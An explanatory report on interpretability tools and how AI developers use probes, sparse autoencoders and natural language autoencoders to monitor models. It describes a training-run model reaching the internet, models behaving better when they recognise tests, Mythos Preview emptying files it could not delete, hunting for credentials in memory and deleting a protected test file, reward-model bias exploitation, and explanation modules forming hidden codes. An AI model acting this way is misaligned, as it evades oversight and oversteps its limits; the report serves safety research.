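In September, a model in training reached the internet. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the monitors flagged it within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. If training runs already skipped the probes then, the later layers caught the incident. The three-minute response depended on someone being available to read the alert, which is only practical when the earlier layers remove nearly all the false alarms.

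## The available platforms and the models they can open

OpenAI can run probes on its own agents because it has the models' weights and controls the servers. Other researchers need a model with downloadable weights, enough GPUs to run it, and software that exposes its activations. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus et al., 2024) surveyed 184 papers on the internals of open models and found that 60.6% of those published since February 2023 used fairly weak models, which scored below 40% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test on which guessing gives 25%. In 2019–2020, the median newly released open model was 2.7 times as large as the median model studied, and the ratio rose to 10.3 in 2024.

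### TransformerLens and nnsight on local hardware

TransformerLens is a library for experiments on models that a researcher runs locally. One call runs text through the model and returns its activations, named the same way for every architecture. Researchers can also attach functions that change an activation before the model continues.

Until 2026, TransformerLens's developers had to rewrite each new architecture in the library's own code, so support lagged behind new releases. Version 3.0 keeps the original Hugging Face model and adds an adapter that maps its parts to the library's common names. According to *TransformerLens 3.0* (Larson, 2026), this version supported 48 architectures and 9,000 models at its release in April 2026. The documentation now lists more than 50 architecture families.

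The new version no longer adjusts the weights by default, which can cause errors in older projects. One of the old adjustments removed the average from everything the model writes to the residual stream. For example, the vector (3, 4, 1, 2) has an average of 2.5 and became (0.5, 1.5, −1.5, −0.5). In models such as GPT-2, which already subtract the average before each block, this changes the activations but not the output. An SAE trained on the adjusted activations would still run on unadjusted ones, but its input would be wrong. Users can restore the old behaviour with a compatibility mode.

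At release, version 3.0 also lacked the old option to split a model across several GPUs, which Larson planned to replace within three months. Without that option, a model had to fit on one GPU, and an 80 GB GPU can hold at most about 40 billion parameters at two bytes each.

The other widely used library, nnsight, works with any PyTorch network. On a local server, the choice of library makes little difference to how fast an experiment runs. When Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues ran the same experiment on Llama-3.1-8B with four libraries, each took between 0.33 and 0.35 seconds. TransformerLens took about 21 seconds to load the model, compared with 5 to 6 for the others, probably because it converted the weights. They tested an older version of TransformerLens, and the new version skips that conversion by default.

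### How nnsight and NDIF share one model

nnsight differs from similar libraries mainly in that it can send an experiment to a server where the model is already running. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) is a free service built for this purpose. Northeastern University developed it in partnership with the Delta computing cluster at the University of Illinois, according to NDIF's *The Fabric*.

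Suppose a researcher wants to know where Llama-3.1-8B represents the location of a landmark. The researcher gives the model two prompts, "The Colosseum is located in the city of" and "The Louvre is located in the city of". At layer 5, the researcher copies the activation of the last token of "Colosseum" over that of the last token of "Louvre". The model then completes the second prompt with "Rome" instead of "Paris". This technique is called activation patching. In the design that Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues describe, a remote run has five steps:

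1. **Recording.** The researcher writes ordinary PyTorch code inside a marked block. There, "the output of layer 5" is only a placeholder, and each operation on it adds an entry to a list without computing anything. The library can check the list with fake tensors, which have shapes but no contents, to catch mistakes such as a wrong dimension.
2. **Building the graph.** At the end of the block, nnsight turns the list into an intervention graph. One link, called a getter, takes the activation out of the model. Another, called a setter, puts the changed version back.
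3. **Sending.** The library converts the graph to JSON, a plain text format, and sends it to NDIF. The researcher only has to add the setting "remote=True" to the code.
4. **Running.** NDIF starts the model on the two prompts. When the computation reaches layer 5, the server runs the researcher's operations and then continues with the changed activation. If several GPUs hold parts of a tensor, the server joins the parts, applies the operations and splits the result again.
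5. **Returning.** The server sends back only the values that the researcher marked for saving. It deletes every other value in the graph as soon as no later operation needs it.

The graph can't contain loops. A researcher can't overwrite layer 5's output with something computed from layer 20 in the same pass, because layer 20 runs after layer 5. That experiment needs two passes, but a researcher can put both in one request so that the intermediate values stay on the server.

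The graph is separate from the model, so one loaded copy of the model can serve many people. The server attaches a user's graph, runs it and detaches it before the next request, leaving the original weights unchanged. Anthropic's internal tool Garçon instead lets researchers attach arbitrary code. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues consider this unsafe on a shared model, so each Garçon user needs a separate copy. For Llama-3.1-405B, the weights alone take 810 gigabytes of GPU memory, so ten separate copies would need 8.1 terabytes.

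Running the experiment next to the model also reduces network traffic. Petals, an earlier system for sharing large models, sends activations to the user's computer for editing and then back to the server. NDIF can compute the final measurement on the server and return a single number per prompt. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues found the two systems about equally fast for ordinary text processing, but NDIF was much faster for activation patching.

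NDIF is less practical for downloading large collections of activations. At two bytes per number, one layer of Llama-3.1-405B produces about 33 kilobytes of activations per token. At 60 megabytes per second, the network speed in the Petals comparison, the activations for 10 million tokens would take an hour and a half to download, and those for 3 billion would take 19 days. A researcher can instead train a probe on the server and download only its weights.

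### Measured speed and waiting times

The next table compares NDIF with a local server that has four H100 GPUs. Each run patches a batch of 32 prompts. The last column, calculated from the other figures, gives the number of runs after which the local server becomes faster overall.

| Model | Local loading | Local run | NDIF setup | NDIF run | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-6.7B | 3.5 s | 0.26 s | 0.32 s | 0.55 s | 11 runs |
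| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.0 s | 0.33 s | 0.52 s | 1.00 s | 8 runs |
| OPT-66B | 23.7 s | 1.89 s | 0.42 s | 2.74 s | 27 runs |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 43.6 s | 1.99 s | 0.70 s | 2.37 s | 114 runs |

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues describe remote execution as faster for models with 3 billion parameters or more. The advantage comes entirely from not having to load the model, since the patching itself was slower on NDIF at all eight OPT sizes they tested. A researcher who has the GPUs and plans hundreds of runs is therefore better off with a local copy. The comparison hardly matters for researchers without the GPUs, because they can't run the model locally.

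Waiting times also depend on the number of other users. In a load test, up to 100 simulated users each requested one layer's output on a prompt of at most 24 tokens. The median response time rose roughly in proportion to the number of users, because the server ran a separate pass for each request. A serving engine would put many requests in one batch. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues planned to add this kind of batching by restricting each graph to its own rows.

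The largest model on NDIF's page *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* is Llama-3.1-405B. The page also shows smaller language models and an image generator, and NDIF offers to load other models on demand, including checkpoints from the middle of training. NDIF's *NNsight* also lists DeepSeek-R1 models but doesn't give their sizes, so they could be the small versions rather than the full 671-billion-parameter model.

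Sources disagree about who can use NDIF. NDIF offers free keys and describes all its models as open for public use. The lmprobe library trains probes through NDIF, and its documentation, *Remote Execution*, warns that access is limited to users in the United States. Researchers elsewhere should confirm that they have access before planning a project around NDIF.

### Trillion-parameter open models

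Some behaviour appears only in the largest models. *vLLM-Lens* cites work by Read and colleagues (2026), who found signs of test awareness in Kimi K2.5 and of evaluation gaming in GLM-5, but not in smaller models. Both models are larger than any that NDIF lists with a size.

The *vLLM-Lens* plug-in, described earlier as a tool for capturing activations, can also steer a model. Unlike capture, steering has to run on every GPU in a tensor-parallel group, or their copies of the residual stream would differ. The plug-in can steer one request while reading activations from another in the same batch. Its lie-detection test took 3 minutes 22 seconds on DeepSeek V3.2 (671 billion parameters) and 5 minutes 43 seconds on GLM-5 (745 billion).

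In its developers' benchmark on OPT-30B, *vLLM-Lens* was 10.6 times as fast as a version of nnsight that runs on vLLM, and 44.8 times as fast as TransformerLens. That version of nnsight was slower even than plain Hugging Face, and the developers attribute most of the gap to problems that a pending update addressed. With the update, nnsight matched *vLLM-Lens* on one GPU and took 1.9 times as long on four. The original results are therefore a poor guide to the speed of newer versions of nnsight. nnsight also gives access to many more places in the model than *vLLM-Lens* does.

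### Libraries that train dictionaries

Most SAE training outside the large companies uses one of three open-source libraries. These libraries rely on other software to open a model and supply its activations, so their limits depend on that software.

- **SAELens** grew up around TransformerLens. It trains SAEs in several designs, including TopK and JumpReLU, and loads published ones such as Gemma Scope by name. That makes it a convenient starting point for someone who wants to use an existing dictionary.
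- **dictionary_learning** gets its activations through nnsight. Its code is compact, which suits researchers who want to change the training method itself.
- **sparsify**, from EleutherAI, follows OpenAI's TopK recipe for SAEs and transcoders. It computes activations during training instead of storing them.

A team could capture activations with a faster tool, such as *vLLM-Lens*, and train a dictionary on the stored vectors. The team would then have to write the code that connects capture to training and keep the token records correct.

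### Neuronpedia and Ember

Hosted dictionaries let people study a model's features without capturing activations or training a dictionary themselves. Besides its dashboards and search, Neuronpedia lets anyone with a browser steer some of its models. It can offer features only for models whose dictionaries someone has trained and uploaded.

Goodfire launched Ember, a commercial interpretability service, in December 2024. Customers sent text to Llama 3.3 70B or Llama 3.1 8B and received the active SAE features along with the model's reply. They could also make a feature stronger or weaker, and a tool called Auto Steer chose features and strengths based on a short description.

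The service could make such a change conditional. In one demonstration, the program strengthened a refusal feature when features for a jailbreak attempt became active. Goodfire reported that this drastically increased resistance to jailbreaks without reducing performance or speed. In another demonstration, a decision tree that used three features classified the sentiment of financial texts with 75% accuracy. Goodfire did not compare the tree with a linear probe on raw activations, the baseline that beat SAE features in Google DeepMind's tests.

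In April 2025, Goodfire added a note to its original Ember post saying that Ember had become a general-purpose platform for many kinds of models and that the post now documented an early application. By early 2026, the company was working on much larger models. Latent Space's *The First Mechanistic Interpretability Frontier Lab* covers a live demonstration in which Goodfire steered Kimi K2, a model with about a trillion parameters. Applying a Gen-Z slang feature at several layers changed the model's style, and the model still used tools correctly. The interview coincided with a $150 million funding round that valued the company at $1.25 billion.

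A style change is an easy test because anyone can see whether it worked. The demonstration shows that steering is fast enough at this scale, but it is weak evidence that the same method can make a model more truthful or safer.

### Comparison of the tools

| Tool | Largest model documented | Engine | Read or edit | Who may use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransformerLens 3.0 | No maximum given; limited to one GPU at release | Hugging Face Transformers | Both | Anyone |
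| nnsight, run locally | Llama-3.1-70B in the 2024 tests | PyTorch; also vLLM | Both | Anyone |
| NDIF | Llama-3.1-405B | PyTorch on a shared cluster | Both | Holders of a free key, possibly only in the US |
| *vLLM-Lens* | Kimi-K2.5, 1 trillion parameters | vLLM | Both, residual stream only | Anyone |
| DMI-Lib | Qwen3-14B | vLLM or Hugging Face | Read | Anyone |
| SAELens, dictionary_learning, sparsify | Depends on the source of activations | PyTorch | Train dictionaries | Anyone |
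| Neuronpedia | At least 27 billion parameters (Gemma 3) | Hosted | Both | Anyone |
| Ember at launch | Llama 3.3 70B | Hosted; engine not named | Both, through SAE features | Customers |
| Goodfire's later platform | Kimi K2, about 1 trillion parameters | Modified SGLang for capture | Both | Goodfire and its customers |

For most academic projects, the choice of platform depends on the size of the model. TransformerLens or local nnsight is enough for a model that fits on one GPU. NDIF suits a few experiments on a model that doesn't fit, and *vLLM-Lens* suits a team with its own cluster and many prompts.

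### Outside access to closed models

Every model in the table has open weights. A tool can read a model's activations only if it loads the weights and runs the model itself, or runs on the server that does. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic release neither the weights nor the activations of their main commercial models. Their public interfaces return text and sometimes the probabilities of a few tokens, which is far too little to reconstruct the activations in the middle layers.

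Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues acknowledge that NDIF can't open GPT-4 or Claude, but argue that their developers could run the same kind of service themselves. Outside researchers would send intervention graphs, and the weights would stay on the company's servers. Providers already control who can use their models on NDIF, because users must first download a model's configuration from Hugging Face, where the provider decides who gets it.

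Keeping the weights on the server would not be enough to keep them secret. The last step of a feed-forward block multiplies a vector a by a matrix W:

y = W a

In Llama-3.1-8B, the input to each MLP down-projection matrix has 14,336 entries. Anyone who can save the matrix's inputs and outputs for 14,336 tokens can solve for the whole matrix, apart from rounding errors, if the inputs are linearly independent. A few long prompts would supply enough tokens. A company that wants to protect its weights must therefore limit which activations leave the server.

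The company could let evaluators submit a probe and return only the scores. The scores can still reveal the activation, because a probe with a weight of 1 on one coordinate and 0 on the others returns that coordinate. If the activation has 4,096 coordinates, 4,096 such probes would reveal all of it. The company could round the scores to yes or no and limit the number of probes, and an evaluator could still test a detector on new prompts. Training an SAE would require the full vectors, so the company would have to trust the evaluator much more.

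Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues report no closed-model developer that offers such access. The outside evaluators named in these tools' documentation work on open models. The UK AI Security Institute built *vLLM-Lens* for open-weight models, and Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, was an early user of Ember, which ran on Llama. An evaluator can use these tools to check a published probing method on an open model, but the result may not carry over to a closed model with a different architecture and training.

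## Interpretability tools at the developers of frontier models

Outsiders can't inspect the internals of closed models, so the main evidence of how Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind use interpretability tools comes from the companies' own reports. Before a release, researchers can spend hours on a single transcript and combine slow methods, but a tool running on live traffic has to score every request while the user waits. The companies report using SAE features, steering and written explanations of activations mostly before release, and probes on live traffic.

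Anthropic has published the most detail, in the system cards that accompany its models. The table shows four examples.

| Model | Question | Internal methods | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | Does the model behave well only because it recognises tests? | SAE features, steering, probes | With recognition suppressed, it was still at least as aligned as earlier Claude models |
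| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Why did early versions answer English prompts in other languages? | Natural language autoencoder, explained below | Researchers found faulty training data |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Which training episodes involve cheating or unsafe actions? | SAE features | Anthropic mitigated some of the training problems |
| Claude Opus 4.7, April 2026 | Does the model behave well only because it recognises tests? | Steering | Anthropic released the model with the question partly open |

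### Suppressing evaluation awareness before release

A safety test reveals little if the model behaves well only because it recognises the test. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes comparing the model's internals during training, probing for evaluation awareness and suppressing it. *Tim Hua's Shortform* notes that SAE features related to evaluations became active more often during post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Suppressing such features increased misaligned behaviour in some cases, although Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested* reports that the model remained at least as aligned as its predecessors.

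In the system card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic describes the method in more detail. An automated pipeline wrote pairs of similar prompts. In one prompt of each pair, an agent recognises that it is in a test, and in the other it doesn't. Subtracting the activations on the second kind from those on the first gives a direction v at every layer. During the safety tests, the researchers subtracted a small multiple of it from the residual stream at every token:

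x_new = x − α v

They set α so that the change was about a tenth of the average activation length in the middle layer, because stronger steering produced odd text. As a control, they steered with directions from unrelated pairs, such as a train arriving at a station and a train leaving it.

Suppressing evaluation awareness moderately increased misaligned behaviour, mainly cooperation with people trying to misuse the model. The rate was still lower than for unsteered Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. The experiment used an early version of Mythos Preview, so it is only indirect evidence about the final version.

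According to AllThings.How, the same kind of suppression increased deceptive behaviour more in Opus 4.7 than in earlier models, and Anthropic acknowledged that it had not fully resolved the finding before release.

### Monitoring a training run with SAE features

Anthropic also used an SAE to search through Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning transcripts. This was the first time it had done so on this scale. The search had five steps:

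1. An automated pipeline found SAE features for chosen concepts, including reward hacking, deception and distress.
2. Researchers periodically sampled transcripts and recorded each feature's highest activation on each one.
3. The program flagged a transcript if that value was in the top 1% relative to a calibration set.
4. A Claude model grouped the flagged transcripts. The pipeline removed groups in which a feature was active for an uninteresting reason, such as a text about deception.
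5. People read the most concerning groups.

The fourth step is necessary because a top-1% rule always flags something. With 50 independent features, about 39% of ordinary transcripts would exceed at least one threshold.

In one flagged episode, a bug had left the model without a tool for deleting files, so the model emptied them instead. A feature that Anthropic labels "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" was active while it planned this. The workaround solved the task, but rewarding it could have taught the model to ignore restrictions. Anthropic says it sometimes mitigated problems found this way but never used feature activations as a training signal. Training against a feature could teach a model to avoid activating it while keeping the behaviour.

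Steering experiments showed that these features are unreliable controls. In one transcript, Mythos Preview searched a running program's memory for login credentials. Weakening an "unsafe and risky code" feature reduced this behaviour because the model pursued the task by ordinary means, but strengthening the feature also reduced it because the model refused more often. A team that tested only one direction could have misunderstood what the feature does.

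### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and live traffic

OpenAI's best-known SAE study of misaligned behaviour is *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). Researchers fine-tuned models on narrow sets of bad answers, such as insecure code, which made them misbehave on unrelated topics too. The researchers compared SAE features before and after fine-tuning and found a "toxic persona" feature that strongly controlled the effect. Fine-tuning on a few hundred harmless examples largely reversed the misbehaviour. The models were deliberately damaged, so the study shows how a developer could diagnose such a problem but is not an example of interpretability informing a release decision.

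On live systems, the developers mainly use the probes described earlier. OpenAI runs them on its own agents, Google in Gemini, and Anthropic in its cascade. Google DeepMind has published its SAEs mainly for the open Gemma models. Rakuten's detector does use SAE features on live messages, but they come from a much smaller model.

### How a natural language autoencoder works

An SAE describes an activation as a list of features, which someone must then interpret. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, replace the list with ordinary text. Their natural language autoencoder (NLA), published by Anthropic in May 2026, consists of two modules:

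- The **activation verbalizer** is a copy of the language model under study. It receives a fixed prompt with one special token, whose usual vector the program replaces with the activation. The verbalizer then writes an explanation, usually four or five short passages.
- The **activation reconstructor** is another copy, cut off at the layer that supplied the activation. It reads only the explanation. A learned linear map with a constant turns its activation at the last token into an estimate of the original.

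With h as the original activation, z as the explanation and R(z) as the reconstructor's estimate, training minimizes the average of

‖h − R(z)‖².

Both modules need a warm start because they begin as copies of the original model, which has never received a middle-layer activation as a token, and the verbalizer initially writes nonsense. The researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 summarise passages of up to several hundred words as lists of what a language model would need to track to predict the next token. They then trained the verbalizer to produce the summary from the activation at the end of the passage, and the reconstructor to produce the activation from the summary.

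In joint training, the reconstructor learns by ordinary regression and the verbalizer by reinforcement learning. Suppose the verbalizer writes four explanations of one activation, and their reconstructions have squared errors of 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. The average is 0.3, so training makes the first explanation more likely and the last one less likely. A separate penalty keeps the verbalizer's output from drifting too far from its starting style.

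The warm start explained 30–40% of the variance in the activations, and joint training raised this to 60–80%. The squared error does not require the text to be readable or true. In early experiments without the warm start, some verbalizers produced garbled text that the reconstructor could still decode. To check the final versions for hidden codes, the researchers paraphrased the explanations, shuffled their points and translated them into French, which made reconstruction only slightly worse.

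### Results in audits

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes trying an early version of this method alongside SAE features and attribution graphs. Early checkpoints of the model sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or other languages. The explanations mentioned that language long before the model used it, as if the user's first language were "really" Russian, for example. This led the researchers to suspect that someone had translated the prompts in some training examples into English but left the answers in the original language, and they then found such examples.

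In another case, a rigged tool returned 492 for a calculation whose answer was 491, and the model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The explanations suggested that the model had already worked out the answer and relied on its own result. An attribution graph supported this account, because a feature for "ends in 91" outweighed one for "ends in 92".

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also ran a controlled auditing game. They used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that had learned to exploit supposed biases in reward models, the programs that score answers during training. For example, it added chocolate to recipes because fabricated documents described reward models as preferring this. An AI agent had to find the common reason for such habits. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that agents with an NLA but no access to the training data succeeded in 12–15% of attempts,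 compared with less than 3% for agents with other tools.

Most attempts still failed. The result also depended on the layer: the output of an NLA two-thirds of the way through the model didn't mention reward models, while the output of one just before the midpoint did. When agents could search only the pretraining data, they often found the fabricated documents almost immediately, and the NLA didn't help. The method is most useful when the cause isn't in a searchable dataset.

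To measure evaluation awareness, the researchers generated explanations for 50 random tokens in each reply. They counted a reply as showing awareness if a grader found a sign of it in any of the explanations. By this measure, Opus 4.6 showed awareness on 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and in less than 1% of real conversations with users who had agreed to the use of their data.

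The any-of-50 rule is sensitive to small error rates. If a grader wrongly flagged one explanation in 1,000, and errors were independent, it would wrongly flag about 5% of replies. The low rate on real conversations suggests that such errors are rare there, but they may be more common on test questions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the numbers to compare tests, and they don't treat 26% as the model's own estimate of the probability that it is being tested.

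### Invented details

NLA explanations often contain false claims. For a prompt about a rabbit and a carrot, one explanation included the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which did not appear in the prompt. The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* reports that claims about general topics were correct about 64% of the time, compared with 24% for specific details. Joint training did not noticeably reduce the rate of false claims.

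Claims that recur at several neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true. On average, removing a true claim from an explanation harms reconstruction more than removing a false one, but this difference isn't reliable enough for checking a single sentence. The researchers therefore look for repeated themes and confirm important findings with another method.

Comparing an explanation with the original text can only check claims about that text. In one Mythos Preview transcript, the model deleted a test file that its instructions protected, and explanations for about 10% of tokens referred to a grader. Anthropic's SAE had active features for rule-breaking but none for graders, and the company attributes this absence to limits of the SAE. But the prompt had mentioned rewards for passing tests, so some explanations may have reflected the prompt more than any plan to deceive a grader.

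Outside researchers question whether good reconstruction makes an explanation informative. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites a similar system by Chalnev, whose explanations identified the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, although linear probes classified the same activations better. The main criticism in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) is that an explanation can identify an activation without describing it.

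*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) tested the idea on artificial data with known ground truth. Pairs of modules trained together consistently developed private codes, in which reconstruction depended on false statements. This result conflicts with the paraphrasing results from Claude, although the artificial setting may make such codes more likely than ordinary text does.

### The cost of reading one activation

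An NLA generates about 500 tokens for each activation. The table compares operation counts for Gemma 3 27B, whose activations have 5,376 numbers. It counts two operations per weight and leaves out the verbalizer's prompt.

| Tool | Operations per activation | Relative to the SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 11,000 | 1/260,000 |
| SAE encoder with 262,144 features | 2.8 billion | 1 |
| Natural language autoencoder | 27 trillion | 9,600 |

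Explaining every token of a 10,000-token transcript would produce 5 million tokens of text, which would cost $75 at the price assumed earlier for a large model, $15 per million output tokens. Explaining a sample of 50 tokens would cost about 38 cents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to explain every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens, and they rule out using an NLA on every token of a training run.

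NLAs and SAEs are much closer in training compute. Joint training of the NLA for Gemma 3 27B took a day and a half on 16 H100s, or 576 GPU-hours, excluding the warm start. Under the assumptions of the earlier SAE budget, training the SAE in the table on 16 billion examples would take about 380 GPU-hours, excluding activation capture. Training an NLA for a few audits is therefore feasible, and a team can then use a probe or SAE to choose which tokens to run it on.

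### From prototype to deployed tool

Developers have deployed probes despite several unsolved problems, some of which affect SAEs and NLAs more.

| Gap | Published solution |
|---|---|
| Model updates | Partial: reuse or fine-tune the tool after a small update, retrain it after a large one |
| Low-precision serving | Workaround: train on activations from the deployed version |
| Mixture-of-experts models | Yes for the residual stream; partial for activations inside the experts |
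| Privacy of stored activations | Workarounds that limit what a team stores |
| Security of weights | Partial: keep the tools on protected servers and restrict their output |
| Reliability targets | None shared by the developers |

A model update can break a probe, because a probe works only while the model represents its concept in roughly the same direction. Suppose a probe has weights (1, 0) and a threshold of 4. An activation of (5, 0) scores 5, so the probe detects the concept. If an update rotates that activation to (3, 4), the score drops to 3 and the probe misses it. Replacing a linear probe takes little work, because the team can run its old labelled prompts through the new model and fit the weights again.

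SAEs are harder to replace, but a small model update may not require a new one. In *SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models* (2024), Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues found that SAEs trained on the base versions of Mistral 7B and a small Qwen model also reconstructed the chat versions' activations well. This did not hold for the original 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. For Mistral, fine-tuning the base SAE on 5 million chat activations made it competitive with one trained from scratch on 800 million.

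Anthropic found that the causal effects of individual features in Mythos Preview often changed during post-training. A team would need to repeat its steering tests after an update, even if the SAE's explained variance stayed the same, because good reconstruction doesn't guarantee that a feature still has the same role.

*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) reused NLAs on lightly fine-tuned models without retraining. Reconstruction became noticeably worse only for the largest model, but that exception matters for frontier developers. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) instead trains one shared module to explain activations from several models, which could reduce the work for each new model.

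Inference engines often store weights in 8 or 4 bits to save memory, and the rounding changes the model's activations. A team can avoid a mismatch by training its probe on the deployed version of the model, but a provider that serves several versions has to check the probe on each one.

Mixture-of-experts models can turn a small rounding difference into a large one. A router scores the experts and sends each token to those with the highest scores. If two experts score 2.001 and 2.000, both scores become 2 in bf16, and the engine may choose a different expert than it would at higher precision. Later layers then receive a different vector. The SAE suites for Qwen and Goodfire's work on DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K2 show that SAEs can handle the residual stream of such models, but not how often rounding changes a probe's classification.

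Activations can reveal private information about users. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that explanations from natural language autoencoders (NLAs) sometimes quoted the original text word for word and revealed traits such as a user's gender or occupation. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tests whether an NLA can recover a writer's native language from activations on an English essay.

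Someone with the model's weights and an ordered set of activations can reconstruct the text one token at a time, because each activation depends only on its own token and the ones before it. At each position, they run every token in the vocabulary through the model and keep the one whose activation matches. For 1,000 tokens and a vocabulary of 150,000, that means testing 150 million candidates, which would take about three hours at the speed of one of Goodfire's eight-GPU servers. Removing names from the records would not prevent this reconstruction.

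Shuffling makes the attack harder but complicates deletion. If a user asks a company to erase a conversation, the conversation's activations may be spread over thousands of files, so the company needs an index to find them. Training on synthetic text, removing personal information and storing only scores all reduce the risk, but they make the training data less representative.

A company has to protect an NLA as carefully as the model itself, because the NLA contains a full copy of the model and most of a second one, both only lightly changed by training. For a 60-layer model read at layer 40, that is about one and two-thirds copies. SAEs and probes contain no such copy, but the company still has to limit which captured activations leave its servers, since enough of them can reveal a weight matrix.

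Each developer measures the success of its probes differently. Anthropic fixed a refusal rate, Google DeepMind minimized a weighted error, and OpenAI aimed to catch as much as possible. These choices suit different systems, but they prevent a direct comparison of the probes' results.

Targets are even harder to set for audits, because no one can observe whether a model represents a situation as a test. On Mythos Preview, Anthropic's linear probe for evaluation awareness agreed only weakly with the written explanations. A company could still set a limit, before an audit, on how much worse a model may behave under steering without delaying its release. Without such a limit, the people preparing the release have to judge for themselves whether a result like the one for Opus 4.7 should delay it.
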